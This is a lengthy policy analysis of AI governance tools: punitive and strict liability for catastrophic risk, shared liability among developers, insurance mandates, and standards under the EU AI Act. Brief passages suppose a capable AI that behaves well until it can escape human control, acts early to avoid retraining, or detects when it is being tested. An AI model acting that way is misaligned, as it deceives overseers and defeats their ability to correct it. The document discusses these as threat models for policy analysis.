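Even a very small chance of human extinction exceeds these limits. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million in cost-benefit analysis. At that value, the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, without counting future generations. A one in a million chance of extinction therefore has an expected cost of $80 billion. Even if a smaller accident were certain to come first, the award would bankrupt the $50 billion developer.

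Weil would require developers of potentially dangerous models to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for more capable models. A developer without an insurer or enough capital of its own could not release the model. Weil admits that this requirement partly regulates developers before any harm occurs. If warnings proved unlikely, he would also consider requiring developers to get approval before release, as drug companies do.

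The most dangerous systems may give the fewest warnings, because a capable model that wanted to escape human control might behave well until it was confident of succeeding. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a version of this worry with Weil. Weil replied that some systems would act too early, because their developers might otherwise retrain them and change their goals. Others might care so much about one narrow task that they wouldn't mind getting caught afterwards. He doesn't claim to know how common such failures would be.

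He also points out that the warnings needn't happen. If developers expect to pay for small accidents, they may take enough care to avoid them all. The logic is sound, but it depends on what developers believe. The executives who most need deterring are those who are sure their model is safe, and they will expect neither a catastrophe nor a warning.

### Putting a number on the risk in court

A jury would need an estimate of *N*. Weil suggests examining specific routes by which a model could cause a catastrophe. For each route, evaluators would estimate the probability that the model is able to take it and the probability that it would do so if able. If a model had a 2% chance of being able to sabotage a power grid and a 1% chance of doing so if able, and the damage would be $1 trillion, this route would add $200 million to *N*. The total across routes is a minimum for *N*, since evaluators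 will miss some routes.

The estimate must reflect what a reasonable developer would have thought when it trained or released the model. An accident may reveal something that the developer should have known, but the jury must not treat the failure as if it had always been obvious. The jury also should not reduce the estimate because the developer has since withdrawn the model.

Weil accepts that juries will make mistakes but thinks random errors are tolerable if they aren't biased toward high or low awards. This argument is weaker when damages approach the developer's total assets. Awards that are too low reduce what the developer pays, but plaintiffs can't collect the part of an award that exceeds those assets, so random errors lower the average payment.

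He also replies that regulators have to estimate the same risk, earlier and with less evidence, and must then decide what companies should do about it. This is only partly convincing, because a regulator can often work with a rougher estimate. If one expert puts the chance of the $10 trillion catastrophe at one in 100,000 and another puts it at one in 1,000, the punitive award rises from $1 billion to $100 billion, but a $5 million test might be worth requiring on either estimate.

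The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler method, which he called "foom liability" after a slang term for AI that rapidly improves itself. According to AXRP, a court would use a checklist of the ways AI could kill everyone, and punitive damages would rise exponentially, by a fixed formula, with the number of items that applied to the accident. If each item doubled the damages, for instance, three items would multiply them by eight and six by 64. Hanson wanted to limit the discretion of judges and juries.

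Weil considers this formula arbitrary. It gives every item equal weight, and a system may be only partly self-improving, so a jury would still have to use its judgment. But under Hanson's approach, a developer could roughly predict how much it would owe. When Filan suggested looking for a simple formula that approximated Weil's, Weil agreed that this would be valuable and said a legislature could write one into law, but he didn't think anyone yet knew how to design it.

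### What American law allows

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil's clinical trial example might involve neither. The Constitution's guarantee of due process also limits the size of awards. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable, and the punitive damages in Weil's example are 200 times the compensation.

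Weil argues that the recklessness requirement doesn't fit the main purpose of punitive damages, which is to deter conduct that compensation alone would deter too little. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell made a similar argument in 1998. They reasoned that if only one in four injurers has to pay, a court should order that one to pay four times the harm. Courts haven't adopted this rule, and Weil doesn't expect them to adopt his own proposal.

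He puts more hope in legislatures. A state could drop the recklessness requirement by statute, which might also ease the constitutional objection because developers would be warned in advance. No court has tested this. Existing law may already allow punitive damages in the worst cases. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite them by defending a dangerous release on the grounds that it couldn't have reduced the danger. But the jury would be punishing outrageous conduct, so the award might bear no relation to *N*.

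In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a model bill that would apply the strict liability part of the idea to frontier developers. Injured people could sue individually or as a group for up to six years after discovering the injury, and developers could not use contracts to make others cover their losses. The bill would make compensation easier to win, but under strict liability alone the $50 billion developer would still expect to pay only $50 million for the $1 trillion risk.

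### Making rivals share the bill

When a catastrophe exhausts one developer's assets, another option is to have all the other developers cover the rest, as Friedman (2025) proposes in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*. American states already do something similar when an insurance company fails. Each developer's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by factors such as its computing power, model size and AI revenue.

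Suppose there are five developers worth $50 billion each, and one creates a 0.1% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. Together they could pay $250 billion, so the industry would expect to pay $250 million, compared with $50 million if that developer were liable alone. This is a quarter of the expected harm of $1 billion. Friedman cites an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and the five developers could pay less than 2% of that.

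The larger benefit may come from developers watching one another. Each of the four rivals would expect to lose $50 million because of the risky model, so together they would have reason to spend up to $200 million to remove the danger. They might share safety methods, pay for audits or form a joint insurance fund that charged careless members more. A company would also gain when its rivals copied its safety methods, because their accidents would cost it money.

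This assumes that developers can see and influence what their rivals are doing, but they guard their secrets closely, and each might leave the monitoring to the other three. They might also use safety agreements to keep out new competitors. That danger would grow if Congress exempted the agreements from antitrust law, as Friedman suggests it could. Computing power, model size and revenue also measure how big a company is better than how careful it is, so a developer that doubled its safety spending might still owe the same share.

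Friedman considers the objection that companies will take more risks if their rivals pay for the damage. Making the responsible developer lose everything before its rivals pay would largely prevent this, since the developer would be no better off than it is now. But bankruptcy might send its staff and models to a less careful owner, so Friedman also considers having rivals pay earlier and treating their payments as loans that the developer must repay.

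The plan still depends on a working court finding a developer liable. It could complement Weil's proposal by helping to pay awards that would bankrupt a single company, but neither would help if a catastrophe came without warning and ended the legal system.

### Should tort law be the main tool?

Weil wants tort law, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence, to be at the centre of AI governance. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung want tort law to fill the gap until regulators have proper powers, and to support the regulators after that. They would probably choose regulation over tort law if they could have only one.

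They worry that the developers most eager to release powerful models will be the ones that most underestimate the danger, just as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimates the item's value. Fear of lawsuits won't restrain a company that sees no risk. They add that cases take years and usually end in settlements, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. Weil answers that insurers would be more cautious than an overconfident developer, and that a statute could set the liability rules before any case arose.

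Weil's best argument for liability is that regulators can require existing safety practices, but no known set of rules would make an arbitrarily powerful AI system safe. A developer that has to pay for every accident has a reason to look for better methods, or to wait for them. Van der Merwe and colleagues agree that strict liability provides this incentive. They see another advantage in tort law because companies would find it harder to influence many courts than one agency.

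Weil would use subsidies to protect useful work that strict liability might discourage. Ramakrishnan doubts that subsidies could be precise enough. Suppose a user asks for code that could help defend a network or attack one. A strictly liable developer has a reason to refuse even if nearly every user who asks is honest, and a general grant for AI research wouldn't change that. Only a subsidy for giving that particular answer would remove the reason to refuse, and it is hard to imagine a government administering one.

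According to Weil's *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), another critic, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, thinks it is too early to rely on existing tort law because the norms of AI are still forming. This is a better objection to negligence, which often compares a company's conduct with accepted practice, than to the strict liability Weil proposes.

Weil concedes that some dangers need tools other than liability. A developer may be unable to protect its models from hackers working for a foreign government, however much it would owe for a theft. A government that took over AI development could generally shield itself from lawsuits. If one company publishes a model that helps its rivals catch up, the leading companies may respond by rushing out a dangerous model, but no court would make the first company pay for the resulting accident.

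The two sides are closer than this suggests, because Weil's plan for the largest harms depends on legislatures changing the law and requiring insurance before release. Developers would then need an insurer's approval to deploy a model, so the plan does not rely on tort law alone.

Ramakrishnan has moved further towards regulation. In September 2024 he argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities hadn't yet emerged, and that tort law was the best way to regulate AI. In 2026 he wrote that such capabilities were now emerging and that regulation was urgent. Weil still defended liability as the "central pillar" of AI governance in a February talk advertised by Harvard College (2026).

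Ramakrishnan also lists ways legislatures could strengthen liability. They could impose extra damages on a developer that failed to investigate or disclose the harm it caused. They could also make a developer's directors and senior managers personally liable if it caused a catastrophe without having hired independent evaluators, or without using a precaution that a comparable rival had used. These individuals couldn't cover a $1 trillion loss either, but they would have a personal reason to prevent one, even when the company had nothing left to lose. Ramakrishnan doubts that these measures would be enough, because any threat of damages still gives a developer some reason not to look for problems.

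## Insurance as a check on AI developers

A developer that fears lawsuits may prefer not to know how dangerous its model is. Its insurer has more reason to find out, because it will have to pay for accidents, and it can ask for test results before selling a policy.

An insurer can do much of what a regulator does. It can charge a careless customer more, require particular safeguards, inspect the customer's work and refuse to cover a company it considers too dangerous. It can make the customer pay the first part of any loss (the deductible), and it can reject a claim if the customer broke the policy's terms. Insurers also pay for safety research. American car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars protect people in a crash, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

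Once an insurer has sold a policy, it gains from preventing accidents, even if fewer accidents might shrink its market. It keeps the money it would have paid in claims, and lower losses let it charge lower premiums than its rivals. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* adds that government regulators have no general advantage in information and are not paid by results.

Insurance does not replace liability. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) argues that insurance probably won't work without liability. It comments on a 2025 draft report for California, which suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the cost of the harm they cause.

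### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company may take less care when someone else bears the loss, a problem economists call moral hazard. Suppose a wealthy developer has a 1% yearly chance of causing $1 billion of harm, and a $3 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution saves the developer an expected $5 million, so it is worth buying. If the developer insures itself fully for a flat $10 million a year, the precaution no longer saves it anything. But if the insurer can check for the precaution and charges only $5 million to customers that take it, the developer has a reason to take it.

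Here the insurer has only undone the harm its own policy caused. The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz think most of what people call regulation by insurance does no more than this. They make a similar point about deductibles, which restore a customer's caution only by leaving part of the risk uninsured.

The result is different for a company that couldn't pay for the accident. Without insurance, a developer with only $100 million would expect to lose $1 million a year, and the precaution would save it $500,000, so the developer would skip the precaution. It also wouldn't choose to buy a policy that cost $10 million. If the law required it to buy one, and taking the precaution cut the premium by $5 million, it would take the precaution, and harm would be lower than without insurance.

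### Which failures insurance can correct

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Cristian Trout develops this contrast into a general framework, in which insurance can reduce harm only if something else already leads companies to take too little care, and only if the insurer's efforts to reduce harm outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance and could gain from a law requiring it. He says he finished the research before he joined and that the company did not fund it. Trout, a consultant to the company, and its two founders, Dattani and Kvist, also make the case for insurance in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani sits on the board of METR, the evaluator that assessed Anthropic.

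Trout no longer treats developers' inability to pay as the main problem in frontier AI. He estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of cover, and Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each pay that much themselves. Several smaller developers probably couldn't have in 2025. The comparison doesn't apply to a $1 trillion accident, which no insurer would cover and which Weil hopes to deter with punitive damages.

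He now gives more weight to the competitive pressure to neglect safety. A fair premium wouldn't reduce that pressure, because it would only charge a developer for harm the developer was already liable for. To counter it, the insurer would have to require safeguards as a condition of cover. The insurer could be strict because it has no stake in which of its customers wins the race.

Safety research is a better fit for insurers. A developer that pays for it shares the benefit with its rivals, but an insurer that covered all of them would gain from every accident the research prevented. The same insurer would also have reason to protect the industry's reputation. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, public anger and new regulation slowed the whole American nuclear industry, including companies that had done nothing wrong.

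Like Weil, Trout thinks insurers are less prone to overconfidence than AI developers. European law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but a one-in-200-year loss, which forces them to think about rare events. He argues that AI developers neglect such events, citing reports of rushed tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's decision to disband its team working on the control of superhuman AI. These are signs of neglect, but we can't tell from them whether an insurer would have objected.

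He expects much less from insurance when the victims are customers, because companies already lose business when their products fail. Research on pollution supports the emphasis on large accidents. Insurance for routine pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

### When insurers make the effort

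Whether an insurer uses its powers depends on whom it covers, what could go wrong, who owns it and how much competition it faces.

| | More effort to prevent harm | Less effort |
|---|---|---|
| Policyholder | A few large companies | Many small businesses or consumers |
| Risk | Large losses that follow soon after the mistake | Claims that arrive decades later, or criminals who keep changing tactics |
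| Insurer | A specialist, or a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) | A company selling many unrelated kinds of cover |
| Market | One insurer covers most of the industry | Rivals can benefit from its safety work |

Insurance staff told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones, since a customer that could cost the insurer that much is worth sending engineers to inspect. Abraham and Schwarcz point out that competition can weaken this incentive. If one insurer pays to make a customer safer, a rival can offer that customer a lower price the following year.

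A monopoly insurer avoids this problem but may create another under a negligence rule. Courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry, so an insurer that covered the whole industry could limit its losses by keeping that practice undemanding. It would want every developer to meet the existing standard but might have little interest in raising it. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm whether or not the developer met the standard.

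Frontier AI developers are well suited to close supervision by insurers because they are few and large. Their risks are less suitable because models change quickly and courts have barely begun to decide what developers owe.

### Nuclear power

In the 1950s, American electricity companies were reluctant to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, and the government promised to pay for some losses beyond that coverage. The Act also capped what a plant's owner could owe after an accident, which encouraged private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The industry later took over most of the risk the government had carried.

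The money now comes in layers. The owner of each reactor site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor in an industry pool owes up to $158 million. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counted 95 reactors in the pool, so the total is

$500 million + 95 × $158 million = $15.5 billion.

A 5% surcharge on the reactors' payments can raise this above $16 billion. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance*, Congress has to decide whether to provide more money if the pool runs out. An AI pool with only five members would need $3 billion from each to match the reactor owners' layer.

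American Nuclear Insurers, a group formed by insurance companies, sells the first layer. It employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and charges more for those it rates as riskier. A 1981 study inferred from insurers' premiums that they expected one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report had estimated one in every 20,000. A 1992 review of the actual record found the insurers' estimate closer, which is Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a rare disaster. However, the government's estimate dated from 1975, before the Three Mile Island accident, and the 1981 study came out after it. Any premium set after the accident would have benefited from hindsight.

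The insurers also priced only the first layer of losses. Adjusted for inflation, their maximum coverage has not grown substantially since 1957. We can therefore learn little from their record about whether anyone could price the largest losses.

Three Mile Island happened even though its owner had this insurance. Afterwards the industry set up its own inspection body and a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its members to belong to that body and uses its inspections to set premiums. Congress had already made reactor owners liable for one another's accidents in 1975, but the owners did not begin policing one another effectively until one of them had a disaster. This is evidence against Friedman's hope that shared liability would lead AI developers to watch their rivals. Serious incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold since the accident, though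 government inspectors, who can shut a plant down, deserve some of the credit.

### Terrorism and pandemics

Before September 2001, American commercial policies usually covered terrorism at no extra cost. The attacks that month did about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers paid $32.5 billion. Many insurers then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Construction projects stalled because banks often wouldn't lend without terrorism insurance, and the federal government had to share the risk. The government collects flat charges from insurers, and only after an attack, so insurers have little reason to reward safer buildings. Researchers have found signs of moral hazard among the insurers themselves.

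Life insurers had modelled epidemics for years and came through Covid-19 fairly well. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Some of them thought their policies excluded pandemics, but courts ruled that the wording did not.

Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters reasonably well once they have identified them, and badly when they haven't. He proposes that insurers rehearse possible AI disasters, as American law already requires for terrorism. This would at least stop them from covering a catastrophe unintentionally. But nobody has records of a model escaping its developer's control, whereas life insurers could draw on records of earlier epidemics.

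### The warning from cyber insurance

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) regard insurance against computer attacks as the best guide to what will happen with AI insurance. In 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market for insurance against these attacks. Officials hoped insurers would learn which defences worked and give discounts to customers that used them. The market grew, but most insurers still set prices by a customer's revenue and industry and give no discount for better security.

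Insurers rely mainly on questionnaires. A company can truthfully answer that it asks staff for a second proof of identity besides a password, but forget some old accounts that need only the password. A proper inspection would find those accounts, but it costs money, and a customer who finds it intrusive can go to a less demanding insurer.

Insurers can even make it harder to learn from an attack. Schwarcz and Wolff explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025) that the lawyers insurers provide sometimes don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, in case someone suing the customer obtains the report. This reduces what the insurer may have to pay but leaves the next company just as exposed.

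Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI to be even harder for insurers than cybersecurity. Companies don't have to report most AI incidents. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead a large share of an insurer's customers to file claims at once. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have governments require reports, audits and tests. They point out that the government waited until 2022 to pass a law requiring critical infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks, after a decade of hoping that insurers would gather the data.

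Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. Some now scan their customers' systems continuously, and insurers have agreed on certain basic defences. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* likewise credits nervous insurers with helping to make two-factor authentication standard. Trout adds that insurers can test an AI model cheaply by attacking it themselves, which they could never do with a nuclear reactor. This advantage is smaller if the model can detect that it is being tested.

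The two sides also disagree about whether insurers understood the risk. In 2017 the NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion, yet they paid out only 32.4% of that year's cyber premiums in claims. Losses then jumped, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled. Trout blames the pandemic, which sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers. Schwarcz and Wolff date the surge in ransom attacks to 2019 and 2020, so the pandemic can't explain all of it.

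An insurer's profits are weak evidence that its customers are more secure, because it can make money by charging enough and excluding the worst attacks. Trout's fallback argument is that even crude prices help, because a developer that deploys more widely would pay more and might hold back. That could slow the industry as a whole, but a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

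### What AI policies covered in 2026

At the start of 2026, AI companies still relied heavily on insurance policies written for other risks. A policy for professional mistakes might pay if an AI agent put a bug in a customer's software, and a general liability policy might pay if an AI-controlled machine injured someone. Brokers expected such policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, including those from false statements by chatbots. Few of them mentioned AI, so insurers could dispute claims, although courts tend to read unclear wording in the policyholder's favour.

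Some insurers had begun explicitly excluding AI from their policies. In late 2025, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording, was preparing generative AI exclusions for general liability policies. Munich Re, Chubb and start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Trout's employer offered AI cover, but only for small and medium-sized accidents.

Catastrophes remained largely uninsured. Trout is almost certain that existing policies exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. OpenAI and Anthropic could not buy enough cover even for the lawsuits they already faced, because the suits were too large. Insurers told Trout that a few of them might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover against an AI catastrophe, for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of that amount, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber cover. He expects that developers would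 probably find no seller for cover above $500 million.

The law also did not require developers to buy such cover. In January 2026, Trout was still urging governments to consider a requirement. Fines under California's SB 53 are so small that they give an insurer almost nothing to price. Schwarcz and Wolff note that the statute caps them at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.

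### A narrow mandate for catastrophes

Trout warns against making every AI company buy a modest policy for every kind of harm. Insurers would compete for the business, spend little on inspection and wait for claims before working out what to charge. If the law let them, they would exclude the catastrophes that most need attention.

He would instead require only the few developers at the frontier to carry insurance, and only for specified catastrophes, such as an attack with biological weapons or the failure of critical infrastructure. Each would need perhaps $2 billion or more of cover from an insurer with a high financial strength rating. The insurer could not be a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Large technology companies already use captives, and a developer that could satisfy the law by insuring itself would face no outside check. The Price-Anderson Act,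 as reproduced by OpenJurist, is less strict and allows self-insurance to count towards the first layer.

Because ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell policies this large, Trout wants the developers to form a mutual insurer. They could lend it their engineers, and any surplus would go back to them. If they refused, the government could make insurance companies offer the cover jointly, at a higher price.

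A mutual would have expertise that other insurers lack, but it would be less independent. Trout values insurers partly because they don't share the optimism of AI companies, but those companies would own the mutual. No single developer would control the board, but the developers might all prefer low premiums and easy conditions. The requirement for a high financial rating would limit how far the mutual could underprice the risk.

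The mutual would also have very few members to spread losses across. If five developers each paid 10% of a $2 billion limit, the mutual would collect $1 billion a year, and one full claim would use up two years of premiums. Similar models might also fail in the same way at the same time. The mutual would need a large reserve or a promise of public money, which would create its own moral hazard.

A $2 billion policy would pay for only 0.2% of a $1 trillion disaster. Trout answers that the precautions an insurer demands against a $2 billion accident should also make larger ones less likely, at least where the two have similar causes. Weil's proposal relies on the same link, so the doubts about it also apply to Trout's argument.

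Trout accepts that effective private oversight could discourage governments from building their own expertise. In the nuclear industry, self-policing has worked alongside a public regulator that can revoke licences. The industry's inspection body once got a plant owner's top executives removed by leaking damaging information about the company to that regulator.

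## Technical standards and how they gain legal force

Inspectors can check a nuclear plant against published specifications for everything from pipes to emergency drills, but an inspector at a frontier AI developer would have far fewer specifications to use. Most existing AI standards deal with how a company organises its work, and few would help anyone judge whether a particular model is safe to release. Standards also take years to write, and they bind nobody until a law, a contract or a court gives them force.

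### From proposal to publication

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are private bodies that write international AI standards through a joint committee. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, set up an AI committee, JTC 21, in June 2021. National standards bodies belong to these organisations and appoint the committees' experts, who come from companies, universities, public authorities and campaign groups. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

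A standards project usually starts with a vote on whether to approve it. By February 2026, ISO and IEC had approved a project on testing large language models, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Once a project is approved, a working group writes a draft and invites comments. An editor proposes an answer to each comment, and anyone who dislikes the answer can ask the group to reconsider. The draft then goes to a public enquiry, in which outsiders can comment and national bodies vote. A formal vote on the final text usually follows.

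Committees aim for consensus, which ISO defines as the absence of sustained opposition on important points from any major interest. This gives a determined group many chances to delay a draft, even though unanimity isn't required. An ISO standard usually takes about three years, so the one on language models might appear in 2029.

EN 18286, the first standard for the EU's AI Act, describes a quality management system, meaning the procedures a company uses to check its own work. The draft failed its public enquiry, which closed in January 2026 with 1,288 comments. Too few national bodies had voted in favour, and they represented too small a share of Europe's population. The committee scheduled a five-day meeting in London in March to deal with requests for reconsideration. The revised text passed a formal vote in June, and iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives its publication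 date as 4 August.

### Procedures, tests and limits

Suppose a company sells software that sorts job applications. A management-system standard would require the company to put someone in charge of checking for bias, keep records and correct any problems, but the company could meet that standard and still sell a biased product. A test-method standard would specify which applications to run through the software and how to compare the rejection rates of men and women. A performance limit would set the largest difference allowed.

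ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is a management-system standard for organisations of any size that provide or use AI (ISO/IEC, 2026). Independent auditors can certify that a company follows it, and Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate. A customer can learn from the certificate that an auditor found the required procedures in place, but very little about what Anthropic's models can do.

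The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. The framework is voluntary and groups its guidance under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. In July 2024 NIST added a supplement on generative AI, which suggests precautions against dangers such as a model helping someone make biological weapons, but sets no test score above which a developer should withhold a model.

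Test methods exist or are being developed for narrower properties. By early 2026 ISO and IEC were close to finishing one that uses statistics to assess the robustness of neural networks, and another for measuring the accuracy of language-processing systems was at an earlier stage. There are no agreed tests or limits for the most worrying properties of advanced AI, such as the ability to carry out a cyberattack or a tendency to evade human control. Developers set their own in their safety frameworks, so two companies can run different tests on similar models and reach different decisions.

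### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

A standard gains legal force most directly when a law refers to it. Many building codes require builders to follow particular standards. AI laws have so far been less strict. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks, which leaves them a good deal of choice. Texas offers companies a defence that depends partly on following NIST's generative AI supplement.

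European product law relies on a presumption of conformity, which means authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Since 1985, EU legislators have often written only the essential requirements into a law, for instance that a product must be accurate enough for its purpose, and left the details to standards bodies. The resulting standard becomes a harmonised standard with legal effect once the European Commission approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. A company may meet the requirements in another way, but it then has to make its own case that it has done so. For a small firm without a legal department, following the voluntary standard may be the only practical option.

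Customers can impose standards without any new law. A government can refuse to buy AI from a company that lacks a certificate, though this puts no pressure on a company that doesn't want the government's business. Private buyers can write standards into their contracts. The hospital whose AI agent shut down its records could have required the software company to meet a standard on passwords and permissions. If the agent broke that standard, the hospital could sue for breach of contract and perhaps recover some of the $20 million that negligence law might deny it. The injured patient couldn't sue under the contract, because she never signed it.

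A plaintiff in a negligence case could use a technical standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done, though the standard wouldn't decide the case by itself. The leading American example concerns two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. Neither had a working radio that could have picked up the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but in 1932 Judge Learned Hand held the owner liable, reasoning that a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution.

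A developer that ignored a recognised standard on when agents must ask for permission would struggle to defend a negligence claim, and one that followed it could still lose if a cheap extra safeguard would have prevented the accident. A certificate for good management would help less, since the jury would want to know about the particular agent and password involved. When a statute makes a safety standard compulsory, many American courts treat an unexcused breach as negligence in itself. Under the EU's new product liability rules, breaking a mandatory safety requirement can also lead a court to presume that the product was defective.

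Jurors who know little about AI may assume that a developer certified to a weak standard was careful, even if the standard omits the precaution that would have prevented the harm.

### Europe's late standards

The AI Act's strictest product rules apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an online guide, include software that marks exams, sorts job applications or assists in robotic surgery. In May 2023, about two months after GPT-4's release and while the Act was still a bill, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards to support these rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline by the Parliament's researchers, records that the CEN-CENELEC committee missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a revised one of August 2025.

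The drafts themselves were part of the trouble. In February 2025 about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all of them and found problems with their level of detail, their scope and how they fitted together. The Commission also rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as the quality management standard because its idea of risk was too different from the Act's. ISO/IEC 42001 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which a company normally assesses against its own objectives, while the AI Act defines it in terms of the probability and severity of harm. A recruitment firm could manage the risk to its profits and reputation well while its software went on rejecting good candidates. CEN and CENELEC still adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard in March 2026, but complying with it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

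In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC took emergency measures, set out in *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. Comments from the enquiry would then be left for the next version. This saves months but means publishing a standard with known complaints unanswered. The shortcut did not apply to EN 18286 because that draft failed its enquiry.

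By then the high-risk rules were less than a year away. The Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the European Union adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) on 8 July. It took effect on 27 July, six days before many of the duties were due to begin. Rules for uses such as recruitment and exam marking will now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay include the late standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

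Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and complains that Brussels only gave itself more time. Raposo's main objection is that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which better standards wouldn't fix. But the complaint about time is fair whatever one thinks of the Act, because the new dates help only if the committee meets them.

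On 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reported. This was 41 months after the original request. EN 18286 was then the only harmonised standard for the Act, and the others, including those on risk management, accuracy and bias, were still in development.

If the standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications", which also give a presumption of conformity. In February 2026 the Commission said it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. It had reasons to prefer a text that industry and others had agreed on, but relying on one meant that a private committee's delays helped to postpone the law by at least a year. Legislators who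 want to avoid this could set a date after which the government must publish its own specification.

### The Code of Practice as a stand-in

None of these standards deals directly with frontier models. The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked anyone to write standards for those rules. Developers have a Code of Practice instead. Independent experts drafted it with contributions from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025, less than ten months after drafting began.

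The Code's safety chapter is meant for the most capable models. Under the Act, any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations is presumed to be one of them. A developer that signs the chapter promises to write a safety framework and to assess four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. It must decide whether the risks are acceptable before it goes ahead, protect the model against misuse and theft, and report its findings and any serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, which supervises these models.

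The chapter also covers developers' internal organisation. Its eighth commitment requires them to say who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work and who provides assurance that the system is working. These people need enough staff, money, information and computing power to do their jobs. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is devoted to interpreting this one commitment and includes a checklist for developers. It came out fifteen months after the Code, which was less clear because it was drafted quickly.

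The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No Chinese developer was on the list. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show by other means that it does.

Signing the Code of Practice gives a developer less protection than following a harmonised standard would. Regulation 2026/1744 states that codes of practice have limited legal effect and give no presumption of conformity. The Act gives that presumption only to harmonised standards, which national bodies have voted on and the Commission has assessed and cited. Developers may still rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office does not have to presume that they have complied.

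This seems the right arrangement for frontier models. A presumption helps a company by limiting what a regulator can question, and nobody yet knows enough about these models to rule out many questions. However, developers get less certainty in return for signing, which may be one reason to refuse.

### Standardising what nobody can measure

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards requires tests to be reproducible and to show compliance in an objectively verifiable way. This is reasonable for brakes and batteries, but hard to meet when testing AI for dangerous behaviour.

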